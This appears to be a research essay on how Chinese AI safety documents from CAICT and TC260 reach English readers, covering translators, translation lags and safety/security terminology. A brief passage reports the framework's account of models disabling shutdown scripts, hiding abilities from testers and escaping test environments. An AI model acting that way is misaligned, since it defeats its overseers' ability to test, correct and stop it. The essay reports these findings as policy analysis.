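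The language rule may not be the only reason for the absence. The search ended on 23 April 2019, a month before the best-known Chinese document of this type, the Beijing AI Principles, came out. *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a review from the same year, deliberately includes the Principles as its one Chinese document, so that each of the three largest AI "superpowers" is represented. But a single document can't show whether Chinese institutions disagree among themselves.

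All three reviews therefore depend heavily on what Chinese institutions or others have put into English. A reviewer could avoid this by searching CNKI and the websites of CAICT and TC260 in Chinese, or by asking a Chinese-speaking colleague to do so. Elmgren and Guest's searches in Mandarin show that this is feasible, at least for a narrow question.

### How much is missing

Nobody appears to have counted the Chinese documents on technical AI governance that these databases and reviews leave out. The nearest figures cover the natural sciences as a whole. Zhang and colleagues cite Chinese statistics showing that in 2023, Chinese-language journals published about 997,300 articles in these fields, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, a selective international database. The proportion published in Chinese may be quite different for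 AI, where researchers often publish in English at conferences and on arXiv, so these figures can't be used to estimate the proportion for AI safety.

A proper count would require searching CNKI, going through TC260's standards and collecting white papers from each institution's website. It would also require deciding what to include, because a search for *anquan* would bring in much that falls outside ETO's definition of AI safety. Depending on how broad the definition is, China's output could look enormous or not much larger than it does now.

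The Almanac counts about 5,000 fewer articles for China than for the United States. White papers and standards are almost certainly too few to close that gap, so if China's total is far too low, missing journal articles must be the reason. Adding every standard and CAICT report would barely change the total, since a TC260 standard counts the same as a student's preprint, but it would add the documents that reveal most about how China governs AI.

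## How translators and newsletters choose what reaches English readers

A Chinese report that the databases miss can still reach foreign readers if someone translates or summarises it. For AI governance, the best-known intermediaries are CSET, DigiChina, Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, Concordia AI, the Safe AI Forum and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. None can cover more than a small part of what Chinese institutions publish, so their editors' choices strongly affect which reports foreign readers see.

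### The main intermediaries

CSET has its own translation team, which usually translates whole documents. Its version of CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* (2022) links to the Chinese original and to an archived copy, so readers can check the translation even if CAICT's site doesn't open for them. The translators also include the Chinese for some hard-to-translate terms, such as 可信安全, "trustworthiness and safety". Anyone can suggest a document through a request form, but CSET decides which ones to translate. Some of its choices have more to do with American trade and security policy than with AI safety. One recent example, listed in ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026), is China's export control regulation for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

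DigiChina has covered Chinese technology policy since 2017, combining translation with explanation and expert opinion. Its main funder is the Ford Foundation, and an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT supported it earlier. Lately it has published more commentary than translation. The newest item on its home page, dated 16 December 2025, is an analysis of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The page also has a guide to how Chinese writers use the term "agentic AI" and a forum on a message from Xi Jinping to the Politburo. The project seems to have slowed, and it is no longer the place to look for new TC260 standards in English.

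CSIS runs Interpret: China, a free collection of translated speeches, articles and policy documents. CSIS started it in February 2022 with money from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, though its current page names only Carnegie as a funder. In April 2024 Interpret published CAICT's white paper on AI-generated content, a journal article on ChatGPT and national security, a vice-minister's remarks on AI, and the readout of a State Council meeting on rural development. Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, and Creemers, of Leiden University, commented on all four in *Chinese Assessments of AI*. It is unclear how much Interpret has added on AI since.

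Ding writes the ChinAI newsletter largely alone and still publishes it nearly every week. Payment is optional, and all readers get the same issues. Ding reported in *Year 4 of ChinAI (10k readers)* that the newsletter had more than 10,000 subscribers by its fourth anniversary.

Besides its newsletter, Concordia AI publishes a long report, *State of AI Safety in China*. According to *AI Safety in China*, the report's 2026 edition came out on 14 July, and the newsletter was appearing about once a fortnight in the autumn. The newsletter probably has far fewer readers than Ding's. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported over 1,000 subscribers. Some of those readers may be influential, though. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared the first edition of the report with other attendees at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

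The newest of the six is the China AI Bulletin, a fortnightly briefing from the Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks. According to *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, the briefing will have an executive summary that takes a minute or less to read, followed by details on laboratories, technical safety papers, domestic rules, diplomacy and export controls. Its editors follow government filings and standards publications directly, so a TC260 draft could appear in the bulletin long before anyone translates it.

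| Intermediary | What readers get | Who chooses | Host or funder | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Full translations | Staff; the public can make requests | Georgetown University | Summer 2026 |
| DigiChina | Commentary and translations | Staff | Stanford University; Ford Foundation | December 2025 |
| Ding's ChinAI | A featured translation, often with notes | Ding; readers vote on some issues | Readers' payments | July 2026 |
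| Concordia AI | Summaries, analysis and a yearly report | Staff | A social enterprise in Beijing | 29 October 2026 |
| Safe AI Forum's China AI Bulletin | Summaries | Staff | An American nonprofit | May 2026 |
| CSIS's Interpret: China | Translations with expert commentary | Staff, with advice from specialists | Carnegie Corporation | Still funded; recent output unclear |

### How editors choose

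CSIS has published the most explicit criteria. Its staff consider who wrote and published a document, how widely it is cited, and whether it presents the official line or a new argument that might affect policy. They also ask whether it was meant as a signal to people in China or abroad. A CAICT white paper does well by these criteria because CAICT has ties to the industry ministry. A standard on labelling training data would probably do badly because it contains no argument and few scholars cite it, even though developers may follow it line by line. The citation criterion also favours documents that already have an audience.

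The commentary on Interpret adds a second round of selection. Arcesati and Creemers, both China specialists, discussed the four texts mainly as evidence of Beijing's industrial policy, its control of information and its rivalry with the United States. An engineer who wanted to know how CAICT would test a model for harmful output would have to read the translation itself.

Early on, Ding translated whatever he had "really enjoyed reading that week", he said in an interview with McKinsey Global Institute. He still picks most topics himself, but every couple of months he holds a vote. He scans his usual sources, writes short previews of ten articles from the past week or so, and asks readers which one he should feature next, as he explains in *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. Votes from paying subscribers count for more.

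CAICT has done well in these votes, though not every time. It won in January 2026 and again in March, when readers chose the announcement of its new round of tests (Ding, 2026, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). The announcement contained so little detail that Ding translated an older CAICT report instead. The 11 May ballot in Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* included CAICT's safety results for the first quarter, but the next issue listed was about the AI company DeepSeek. CAICT was on the ballot again in July, with tests of AI agents that had found high rates of harmful behaviour in areas other than content.

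Readers don't always prefer technical reports. Ding writes in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* that the most one-sided result in almost 20 rounds of voting went to a commentary on how the West misjudges Chinese AI. White papers were once the newsletter's staple. Ding admitted in *New-type AI Storage Research Report* that by 2025 he had not worked through one properly for a year and two months, though this doesn't mean that Chinese think tanks had stopped writing them.

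When his newsletter ChinAI passed 10,000 subscribers, Ding defended his preference for "unsexy" subjects but warned that newsletters like his, dominated by one voice, can do harm if they grow too big.

Intermediaries also choose which parts of a document to pass on, because few apart from CSET translate long reports in full. For example, Ding and Concordia both covered a November 2025 CAICT report that includes tests of 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. (Ding gives the report's length as 40 pages and Concordia as 58, so they may have used different versions.) Both reported the overall ratings: two models at high risk, nine at medium risk, three at low risk and one at "controllable" risk.

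Outlets differed in what they chose to cover. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, detailed the misuse results. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The newsletter also explained how CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technical maturity. CAICT considers loss of control over a very advanced AI extremely severe but unlikely soon, so it gives that risk medium-to-low priority.

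Ding picked out a test in which CAICT and Ant Group found that 6 per cent of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive content categories. He also mentioned Peking University researchers' finding that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason without stopping. Someone who read only one newsletter would get a fair account of part of the report, but a rather different idea of what worries CAICT.

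### How long translation takes

CSET's lists give the Chinese release date and the English version's date for each document. The translation lag is the time between the two. The five documents below are from CSET's December 2025 list of AI standards.

| Document | Released in Chinese | Translated by CSET | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's technical document on basic safety requirements | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 35 |
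| Draft national standard on the same subject | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 202 |
| Government guidelines for developing AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 456 |
| Draft standard on data annotation | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 573 |
| Draft standard on training data | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 583 |

The median delay is 456 days, or about 15 months. The last two documents are draft standards, and their English translations appeared 186 and 196 days after China adopted the final versions on 25 April 2025. A foreign expert who relied on CSET couldn't have commented on either draft in time.

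Those two lags may be a poor measure of how fast CSET works. It released the first translation four days before the final standards took effect and the second six days after. CSET may have become interested in the drafts only when the rules were about to apply and the final texts were still missing.

An older CSET translation gives a better idea of how long translating takes. CAICT released its 2022 white paper on AI on 12 April that year, and CSET published the English version 55 days later, on 6 June. A note in the translation converts yuan to dollars at the 16 May rate. If the translators added that note while they were working, they had started by day 34, and the translation came out three weeks later. At that speed, most of a 500-day lag must be time when nobody is translating the document.

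CSET's lags vary widely even among white papers, so the two cases don't show that it handles white papers quickly and standards slowly, or that it has slowed down since 2022. Its translation of another CAICT white paper from 2022, on the software frameworks that developers use to build AI, took 465 days. The seven white papers in the list that CSET published in 2023 have lags between 47 and 839 days, with a median of 71. The shortest lag of all, 35 days, is in the 2025 list, for a document that developers were about to use in their safety assessments.

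With only five documents, the median is also sensitive to each one. Without the government guidelines, it would fall from 456 days to 388. CSET chose the five as its most noteworthy translations on one theme, so they can't represent its whole catalogue, let alone the work of other translators.

A bigger problem is that the average lag counts only documents that were translated. When CSET translates an old document, its average gets worse, even though English readers are better off. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Overseas Talent Recruitment* includes a 2011 notice that CSET translated in 2020. Without that translation, the nine-year delay wouldn't be counted at all. A fair estimate, which nobody seems to have made, would start from every CAICT report and TC260 standard released in a given year and count how many had an English version after six months, a year and two years.

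Translation times continued to vary widely in 2026. According to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), CSET had translated two Chinese policy documents from April, on training data and on AI in education, by 21 July. The export control regulation had gone untranslated for about a year and a half.

Summaries appear much sooner than full translations. TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of official documents. Concordia's newsletter discussed it nine days later. For someone preparing a meeting, a summary after nine days is more useful than a full translation after a year, but a researcher comparing the wording of two standards needs the full text.

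### Concordia AI as reporter and participant

Concordia reports on Chinese AI safety work and also takes part in it. It wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Lab, and MIT later added the framework to its AI Risk Repository. Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates the risks of leading models. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. So when its newsletter covers CAICT's benchmark, Concordia is writing about an organisation that does similar work.

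Concordia AI's staff also work in diplomacy. One manager handled its engagement with the United Nations, the international AI summits and unofficial dialogues between experts, and also published research on AI safety in China, according to *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Concordia AI's chief executive called for international red lines in safety testing. This work takes time from the newsletter, and Issue 19 came out late partly because Concordia had been busy at the French summit.

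Readers benefit from Concordia's access and context. Speakers at its 2026 forum in Shanghai included Zhou Bowen, the chair of TC260's AI safety group. Few foreign newsletters could hope for that kind of contact. Concordia's staff also know how much weight a document carries. When experts at the World Internet Conference, a Chinese state-backed event, published a report on catastrophic AI risks in November 2025, Concordia's newsletter noted that official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't mention AI safety. It concluded that experts, not political leaders, were driving the subject. Someone who read only a translation of the report could easily have missed this.

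Concordia has a public position on what its readers should conclude, and this could affect which documents it selects. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, published in *Time*, Tse argued against the idea that China doesn't care about AI safety. An organisation that believes China does care could, without printing anything false, give more space to documents that support that view. It might also be reluctant to criticise a laboratory it writes papers with, or officials it hopes to invite to its next forum.

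Concordia's headlines lean towards the most extreme dangers. When CAICT overhauled its safety benchmark in February 2026, AI Safety in China led with the addition of "frontier risks", meaning severe risks from the most advanced models. In a September headline, it reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology. This focus is to be expected in a newsletter about AI safety, but regular readers may overestimate how much time Chinese regulators spend on such risks.

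If CSET errs, it errs in the other direction. It introduces the TC260 standards chiefly as a way to stop AI models from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, although the February 2024 document also covers algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright. Reading both sources gives a more balanced picture of the committee than reading either alone.

Some of Concordia's reporting is also evidence against the suspicion that it is biased. In its summary of the November 2025 report, Concordia said that CAICT gave loss of control a fairly low priority. It called the absence of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks surprising, and it repeated CAICT's remark that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values. An organisation that wanted only to make China look serious about extreme risks would have played all this down.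 In May 2026, Concordia also reported from its own platform that safety against loss of control was stagnating.

Nobody seems to have publicly criticized Concordia on these grounds, and Concordia doesn't seem to have publicly addressed the question. Researchers could test for bias by listing everything that CAICT and TC260 published in a year and checking what the newsletter left out. Concordia could make this easier by disclosing, whenever it covers an institution, whether it has worked with that institution. Its newsletter does list Concordia's own recent events and papers at the end of an issue, which helps attentive readers.

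The Safe AI Forum is in a somewhat similar position, since it exists to promote international cooperation and also reports on whether China is open to cooperating.

### Machine translation and automated tools

Anyone with a web browser can now get a rough English version of a CAICT report in minutes. But readers still have to know that a document exists, and it has to be public and on a website they can open.

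Accuracy used to be the main objection to machine translation. *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* (Ding, 2024) is a translation of an article by a professional translator who tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on a sentence from an English abstract about "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to talk later. Both tools' Chinese versions meant that there was evidence, with some limits. A scholar would have understood that the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion. A similar error in a safety report could make a doubtful risk seem established.

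AI models have improved greatly since then, so the example is a poor guide to how often they make such mistakes today. But the faulty version read smoothly and gave no sign of the error, so passages that read well still need checking. A researcher who plans to quote a standard should ask someone who reads Chinese to check the sentences that matter, which takes far less time than a full translation.

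Finding the right document is harder to automate. ETO's *Introducing Scout* gives three reasons why Chinese writing on technology is often missing from foreign discussions: there is too much of it, foreigners don't know the main outlets, and people who don't read Chinese find it slow to sift through, even with good translation software. To help with all three problems, ETO launched Scout in September 2023 as a free website and email service offering English summaries of selected Chinese articles. Scout was still active in autumn 2026, when ETO posted its thirtieth set of editors' picks.

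ETO's editors go through new articles from 13 sources and decide which to include in Scout. Software then extracts and translates the title, author and date, and a language model drafts a short and a long summary. An editor checks the drafts against the Chinese text and adds subject tags, and a second editor reviews the result. Scout doesn't host full texts, but readers get the summaries and links to the original, a Google translation and an archived copy.

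CAICT is one of the 13 sources, so its white papers have a regular route to English readers. TC260 and Shanghai AI Lab are not among them, although CSET's analysts can add documents they find in their own reading. ETO's editors also reject articles that merely explain a subject or summarise foreign developments without saying much about China. They might reject a CAICT report that spends half its length on European and American rules, even if the other half describes a new way of testing models.

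ETO advises users to cite the original articles rather than Scout's summaries, which may contain errors, and not to draw conclusions about China's priorities from what Scout includes. Scout saves its readers much searching, but that searching still depends on human editors, and ETO credits 16 people, past and present, with the editorial work.

Other tools cover more ground with less explanation. China AI News Digest (2026) attaches one-line English summaries to a daily stream of Chinese headlines, so official notices appear next to blog posts about them. Zh-ai-community's more selective index lists 40 official documents since 2017, with plain-English summaries of those that have no translation. It has no CAICT white papers. It includes TC260's technical document of February 2024 but not the three national standards that followed in April 2025, so a compliance officer who relied on it would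 be working from the older requirements.

A foreign research group could now have an AI agent check the websites of CAICT and TC260 every week, translate new documents and sort them by subject. For documents that are public and accessible from abroad, this would remove most of the delay seen in CSET's dates. The group would still have to decide which documents a specialist should read, and it would need someone who knew the institutions well enough to tell a ministry's settled view from the opinion of a few authors.

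## Official English versions and the translation of key terms

Some Chinese institutions publish their own documents in English, so foreign researchers don't have to wait for an outside translator such as CSET. In technical AI governance, the most important example is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. When the first version came out in September 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China attached the full English text to its announcement, as Geopolitechs reported. The second version put both languages in one PDF, with the English at the back, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has the same layout, with 48 pages of Chinese followed by about 80 of English.

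### Which documents get an official English version

The Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf has published a full English version of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China put forward in 2025. The report on catastrophic risks that experts at the World Internet Conference released in November 2025 is also in English. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* had contributors from two German universities as well as Tsinghua, ZTE and Sina Weibo, so they may have worked together in English as well as written for English readers.

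TC260 doesn't translate everything it issues. In May 2026 it published a guideline for companies, regulators and testing institutions on ethics and safety in AI applications. TC260 posted its official explanation of the guideline on WeChat in Chinese, and SESEC produced the English version of TC260 (2026), with a warning that the translation is unofficial and the Chinese text prevails. TC260 also leaves the translation of its standards on training data and annotation to outside translators.

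CAICT leaves even its reports on international subjects in Chinese. One example from its 2023 collection is the "Global Digital Governance White Paper", which foreigners might well want to read.

Chinese institutions generally seem to translate texts written to present China's positions abroad, but not those written to instruct Chinese companies. The framework serves both purposes, which may be why TC260 translates it every year.

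An official English text also lets foreigners check what others write about a document. Geopolitechs, for example, wrote that TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) had three categories of risk, including "derivative" risks such as job losses. The official English text has only two, inherent risks and application risks. SESEC correctly dates the third category to version 2.0.

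### Whether texts for foreigners have a different emphasis

Chinese institutions might talk to foreigners about cooperation and catastrophic risk, and to Chinese companies about compliance. There is some evidence for the first half of this. The preface to the World Internet Conference report says that AI governance is fragmenting and that differences between countries hinder cooperation. The Action Plan calls for more compatible standards and more international exchange. By contrast, the foreword to CAICT's January 2026 report starts with a State Council policy on spreading AI through the Chinese economy and quickly turns to what companies need.

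CAICT's Chinese-only reports also have an international outlook. The foreword to a December 2024 CAICT report on AI risk begins with Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, describes risk governance as a task for all of humanity, and draws on foreign governments' experience. These reports differ from the English texts more in purpose than in outlook. CAICT treats foreign practice as something Chinese companies can learn from, while the English texts are meant to win foreigners' cooperation.

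The evidence is weaker still for frontier risk, which the Chinese half of Framework 3.0 discusses repeatedly. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and asks whether the speed and direction of this process could escape human control. A boxed passage describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. The opening principles include a call for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks. A Chinese compliance officer would read all of this well before reaching the English half, so TC260 clearly doesn't reserve such warnings for foreigners.

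Because the framework is bilingual, though, its drafters may have had foreign readers in mind even when they wrote the Chinese. Comparing it with TC260's standards partly avoids this problem. In May 2024, the committee left deception and self-replication out of its draft national standard. Four months later, its first framework warned in English that AI might one day attempt "to seize control from humans". This sequence fits the sceptic's theory that such warnings are meant for foreign readers. A more ordinary explanation is that assessors have to be able to test a standard's requirements, while a catalogue of risks can include speculative ones. The sceptic also has to explain why TC260 mentioned long-term risks in its technical document of February 2024, which it wrote for Chinese developers.

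Press coverage of the framework differs more clearly by language. Science and Technology Daily introduced version 2.0 to English readers with a headline about collaboration, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). China Daily, a state newspaper in English, quoted an expert who said that China was "further aligning with international norms". CNR, a Chinese state broadcaster, covered version 3.0 for its domestic audience in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), which begins with testing and the duties of companies and ends with international cooperation. In that report, an official from the internet regulator's technical centre says that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

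One interview about version 3.0 is available in Chinese and, as excerpts, in English. China Central Television spoke to Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, and 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site for overseas Chinese, reposted the interview as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The interviewer mentions American technology executives who want to slow down the training of large models, and the claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Wen calls this view one-sided. The English excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) leave out this exchange but keep Wen's call for mutual trust between major countries, which came just after it. The editors may have cut the exchange for length.

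This is a small set of documents, and most were included because they are well known abroad. They can show that frontier risk is discussed in Chinese as well as in English, but not how often. To find out, a researcher could take everything that TC260 and CAICT published in one year and measure how much of each text deals with cooperation and with extreme risks. The people measuring this shouldn't know which documents have an English version.

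### CnAISDA's website and name

CnAISDA introduced itself in English first. On 6 February 2025, five days before its launch event in Paris, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reported that the association's new website was only in English and had many broken links. DigiChina found just a few mentions of the organisation on Chinese social media. The founders were probably rushing to have something to show foreigners at the summit, where an official list of side events described the group as China's equivalent of an AI Safety Institute.

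The China AI Safety and Development Association has a different name in Chinese, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and replaces "research network" with "association".

The Chinese name puts development first, following a standard official phrase about "development and security". The English name puts safety first, which suits a body that wants to be seen alongside foreign AI safety institutes. Nobody seems to have explained the difference publicly. It may be deliberate, or the translator may simply have thought the English order sounded better. "Association" also suggests a formal membership organisation, although at the time DigiChina couldn't identify a director or tell whether there would be a secretariat.

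DigiChina found an older website, first archived in September 2024, with the same Chinese name but a different English one, "China AI Development and Safety Network". Geopolitechs uses another, "China AI Safety and Development Network". The Chinese name is the same each time, but anyone who searches for only one of the English names could miss material about the group.

### "Safety", "security" or both

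The word *anquan* appears twice on the cover of Framework 3.0. TC260 translates it as "safety" in the framework's title and as "security" in its own name, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. Others have used "security" when translating the title. China Daily (2024) wrote about a framework on "artificial intelligence security", and a note for the law firm Haynes Boone is titled *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024).

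Either title is too narrow in English, because the framework covers both senses of *anquan*. Under "AI's inherent safety risks", the first version lists foreign export restrictions that could cut off chips and software. Few researchers in Britain or the United States would call an American export rule an inherent safety risk of AI. The heading is less odd in Chinese, because 供应链安全 (supply chain *anquan*) is an ordinary phrase. TC260 translates it as "supply chain security", but China Daily's version of the Wen interview uses "supply chain safety", which suggests preventing accidents.

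The choice between "safety" and "security" matters most in sentences that look like promises. In its first framework, TC260 commits to "putting equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese phrase, 发展和安全并重, also appears in the foreign ministry's Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. If a translator wrote "development and safety", a foreign official could take it as a promise that Chinese companies won't neglect safety to build models faster. "Development and security" sounds more like a statement about state interests, and DigiChina describes the balance between the two as one of Xi's core messages. The Chinese allows both readings, so an official who quotes only one in a negotiation may think China has promised more, or less, than it has.

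A sentence in the foreword to CAICT's 2026 report is hard to translate for a different reason. It compares 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) with "traditional" 网络安全 (cybersecurity) and 数据安全 (data security), and describes AI as harder to test, with more varied risks. All three Chinese terms contain 安全 (*anquan*), so they read as related fields. Translating the first as "AI safety" makes it look like a separate discipline, which many English-speaking researchers think it is. "AI security" preserves the connection but might lead readers to overlook risks from a model's own behaviour.

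Writing "safety/security" avoids the choice, but it leaves readers to work out which meaning applies. Using both words can also create a distinction that isn't in the original. The first framework has a heading "Safety and security risks", although most of the English text refers only to "safety risks". A careful English reader might look for two groups of risks and find only one. TC260 uses "safety" throughout the table of contents of version 3.0.

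I think the best a translator can do is choose the English term by context and print the Chinese beside it when the choice affects the meaning.

### What changes in official translations

The best study of official Chinese translations is about foreign policy rather than AI. In *What's Lost in Translation?*, Mokry summarises research she published in 2022 as a doctoral candidate at Leiden University. She compared the Chinese and official English versions of 91 speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019, focusing on passages about China's view of the world, its goals and the means it would use.

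She sorted the differences into three types. A minor difference doesn't change the meaning, as when "international situation" becomes "world". A difference in degree makes a statement stronger or weaker. A substantive difference changes the meaning. In one policy paper, for example, the Chinese version places the United Nations at the core of the "current" global governance system, and the English version leaves out "current", which removes the hint that the system might change.

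More than half of the documents contained at least one difference, and almost half had one of the two more serious types. The intentions that China appeared to signal changed in 91 per cent of the substantive differences and 68 per cent of the differences in degree. In 70 per cent of the substantive cases, the Chinese version showed more ambition to depart from existing international norms than the English did. In the Chinese text of the report to the 2017 Party Congress, for instance, China intends to speed up the transformation of global governance, while in the English text it has only encouraged its evolution. The Chinese versions also tended to contain more detail, especially about threats.

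The differences appeared in every Party Congress report, but most policy papers and most domestic speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers had none. This is a good reason to doubt the claim by Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, that Beijing's English translations are "never right". He made it to senators at his confirmation hearing, according to MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate*. His advice to go back to the Chinese is still sound. Bell (2022), of the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, also found that the foreign ministry's translations vary in quality, and thought that some of the changes in meaning might be deliberate.

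Mokry's percentages can't be applied to AI documents. She studied texts from the top of the political system, which professional translators at the foreign ministry worked on. A standards committee has different translators and less reason to disguise its ambitions. But her method works just as well on the framework, and the headings of version 3.0 are a convenient place to start.

| Chinese heading | TC260's English | Difference |
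|---|---|---|
| 1.5 可信应用、防范失控 | Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control | None that matters |
| 2.3 人工智能衍生安全风险 | Secondary safety risks from AI | 衍生 becomes "secondary" |
| 3.3 衍生安全风险的应对措施 | Safeguards against derivative safety risks | 衍生 becomes "derivative" |
| 4.3 构建柔性、动态、可控的沙箱监管环境 | Establishing a flexible, dynamic, and controllable AI regulatory sandbox mechanism | An "environment" becomes a "mechanism" |

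These differences are minor by Mokry's standards. An English reader might wonder whether "secondary" and "derivative" risks are separate categories, but the English headings, including "loss of control", are as blunt as the Chinese.

The opening principles are more revealing, and much of their wording has carried over from year to year, so the English of 2024 can be compared with the Chinese of 2026. The first principle in Chinese begins 鼓励发展创新, literally "encourage development and innovation", with no subject, as is common in Chinese official prose. The English begins "We encourage development and innovation" and continues with a statement that "we" will take timely measures against risks. The Chinese reads like a general principle for anyone involved in governing AI, while the English sounds like a commitment, though it is unclear whether "we" means TC260, the government or China as a whole.

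Other differences between the two texts are probably revisions made between 2024 and 2026, though a reader who didn't check the dates could easily mistake them for choices made in translation. The 2024 English begins its list of harms with national security and ends with the rights of individuals. The 2026 Chinese begins with the public's rights and ends with threats to human survival and development. The earlier principles also included a promise to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", which is missing from the corresponding Chinese paragraph in version 3.0.

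Machine translation now makes it easy to check official English versions against the Chinese. Mokry ran the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL and compared the results with the official English. Both tools revealed all the differences in degree. Google Translate revealed about 95 per cent of the substantive differences, and DeepL about 97 per cent. Both missed a case in which the Chinese called China a "great power" and the official English called it a "country". A researcher who doesn't read Chinese could run the same check on a bilingual PDF like the framework in an afternoon.

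### When guidance becomes law in English

A translation can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers about a document's legal force. The official announcement of Framework 2.0 calls it a "technical document" of the standards committee. In the Chinese interview about version 3.0, the presenter describes the framework as guidance rather than mandatory law, and Wen agrees.

English descriptions often obscure the framework's non-binding status. Mark's note says that China "enacted" the first version, though it also calls the guidance non-binding. AGORA, ETO's collection of AI laws and policies, gives an "enacted" date for TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). Digital Policy Alert files the second version under "Cybersecurity regulation" in its entry *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance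 Framework*. The databases may use such labels for anything an official body adopts, and a database with fixed categories has to file a technical document under one of them. But someone who filters for enacted measures or counts regulations will treat the framework like a statute.

English coverage can also make the issuer sound more senior than it is. China Daily wrote that "the Chinese government" had issued version 3.0 of the framework, though it added further down that the framework is not mandatory. Xinhua's Chinese announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), is more precise. TC260 issued the framework after organising research institutes and companies to draft it under the guidance of the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, used a better label for version 2.0, presenting it as a "standards roadmap".

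Quoting a single sentence makes the problem worse. The first framework says in English that "we should register AI systems" above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. This looks like a licensing regime for powerful models when quoted alone, but in context it recommends rules that the authorities might adopt.

Drafts by scholars cause similar confusion. Chinese legal academics sometimes write a complete proposed law, with numbered chapters and articles, and label it 学者建议稿, "scholars' proposed draft". The text looks just like a bill, so if a translator or a footnote shortens the label to "draft AI law", a foreign reader will assume it comes from the legislature or a ministry. An article giving the State Council power to suspend dangerous projects would then look like government policy, when it may be only a few professors' proposal.

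Ignoring a document because it isn't binding would also be a mistake. Wen compares the framework to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company's conduct. Developers had to take TC260's February 2024 technical document seriously even though it wasn't law. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* states in one sentence that the May 2026 guideline "does not create new rules" and builds on existing law. If more translators added a line like that, readers would know whether to look for a binding rule behind the document.

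## What foreign readers have missed or misread

Foreign specialists who read Chinese well can still misjudge a Chinese institution if they see only part of its work. Jeffrey Ding did so with CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, a series of tests of Chinese models that began in April 2024. In mid-2025 he wrote in ChinAI that the benchmark was covering less than before. He withdrew that judgement in March 2026 because he had missed CAICT's tests of 15 models that write computer code.

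### Ding's correction

Ding made the original judgement in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, where he checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still being updated. SuperCLUE-Safety's developers had last added models in January 2024, and the code page for FLAMES hadn't changed since December 2023. CAICT was still publishing quarterly results for the third, but Ding thought their scope was shrinking. The first round had covered subjects such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", while the update of 8 May 2025 dealt only with hallucination, the tendency of models to present made-up information as fact. Ding added that he might have missed something.

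In July 2025, CAICT released coding results for nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two DeepSeek models. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. After finding these results, Ding wrote that he had "wrongly determined" that the benchmark had shrunk.

He may have been too hard on himself, because CAICT may not have released the coding results when *Abandoned?* came out. The article was issue 315 of a newsletter that comes out about once a week at most, and issue 343 appeared in January 2026, so the article dates from mid-July 2025 at the latest.

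The mistake is clearer in January 2026, when Ding repeated the passage about shrinking scope in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. By then the ratings had been out for about six months. CAICT had published the full results in November, and Concordia had probably already summarised them in English in AI Safety in China, a newsletter Ding had recommended to his readers.

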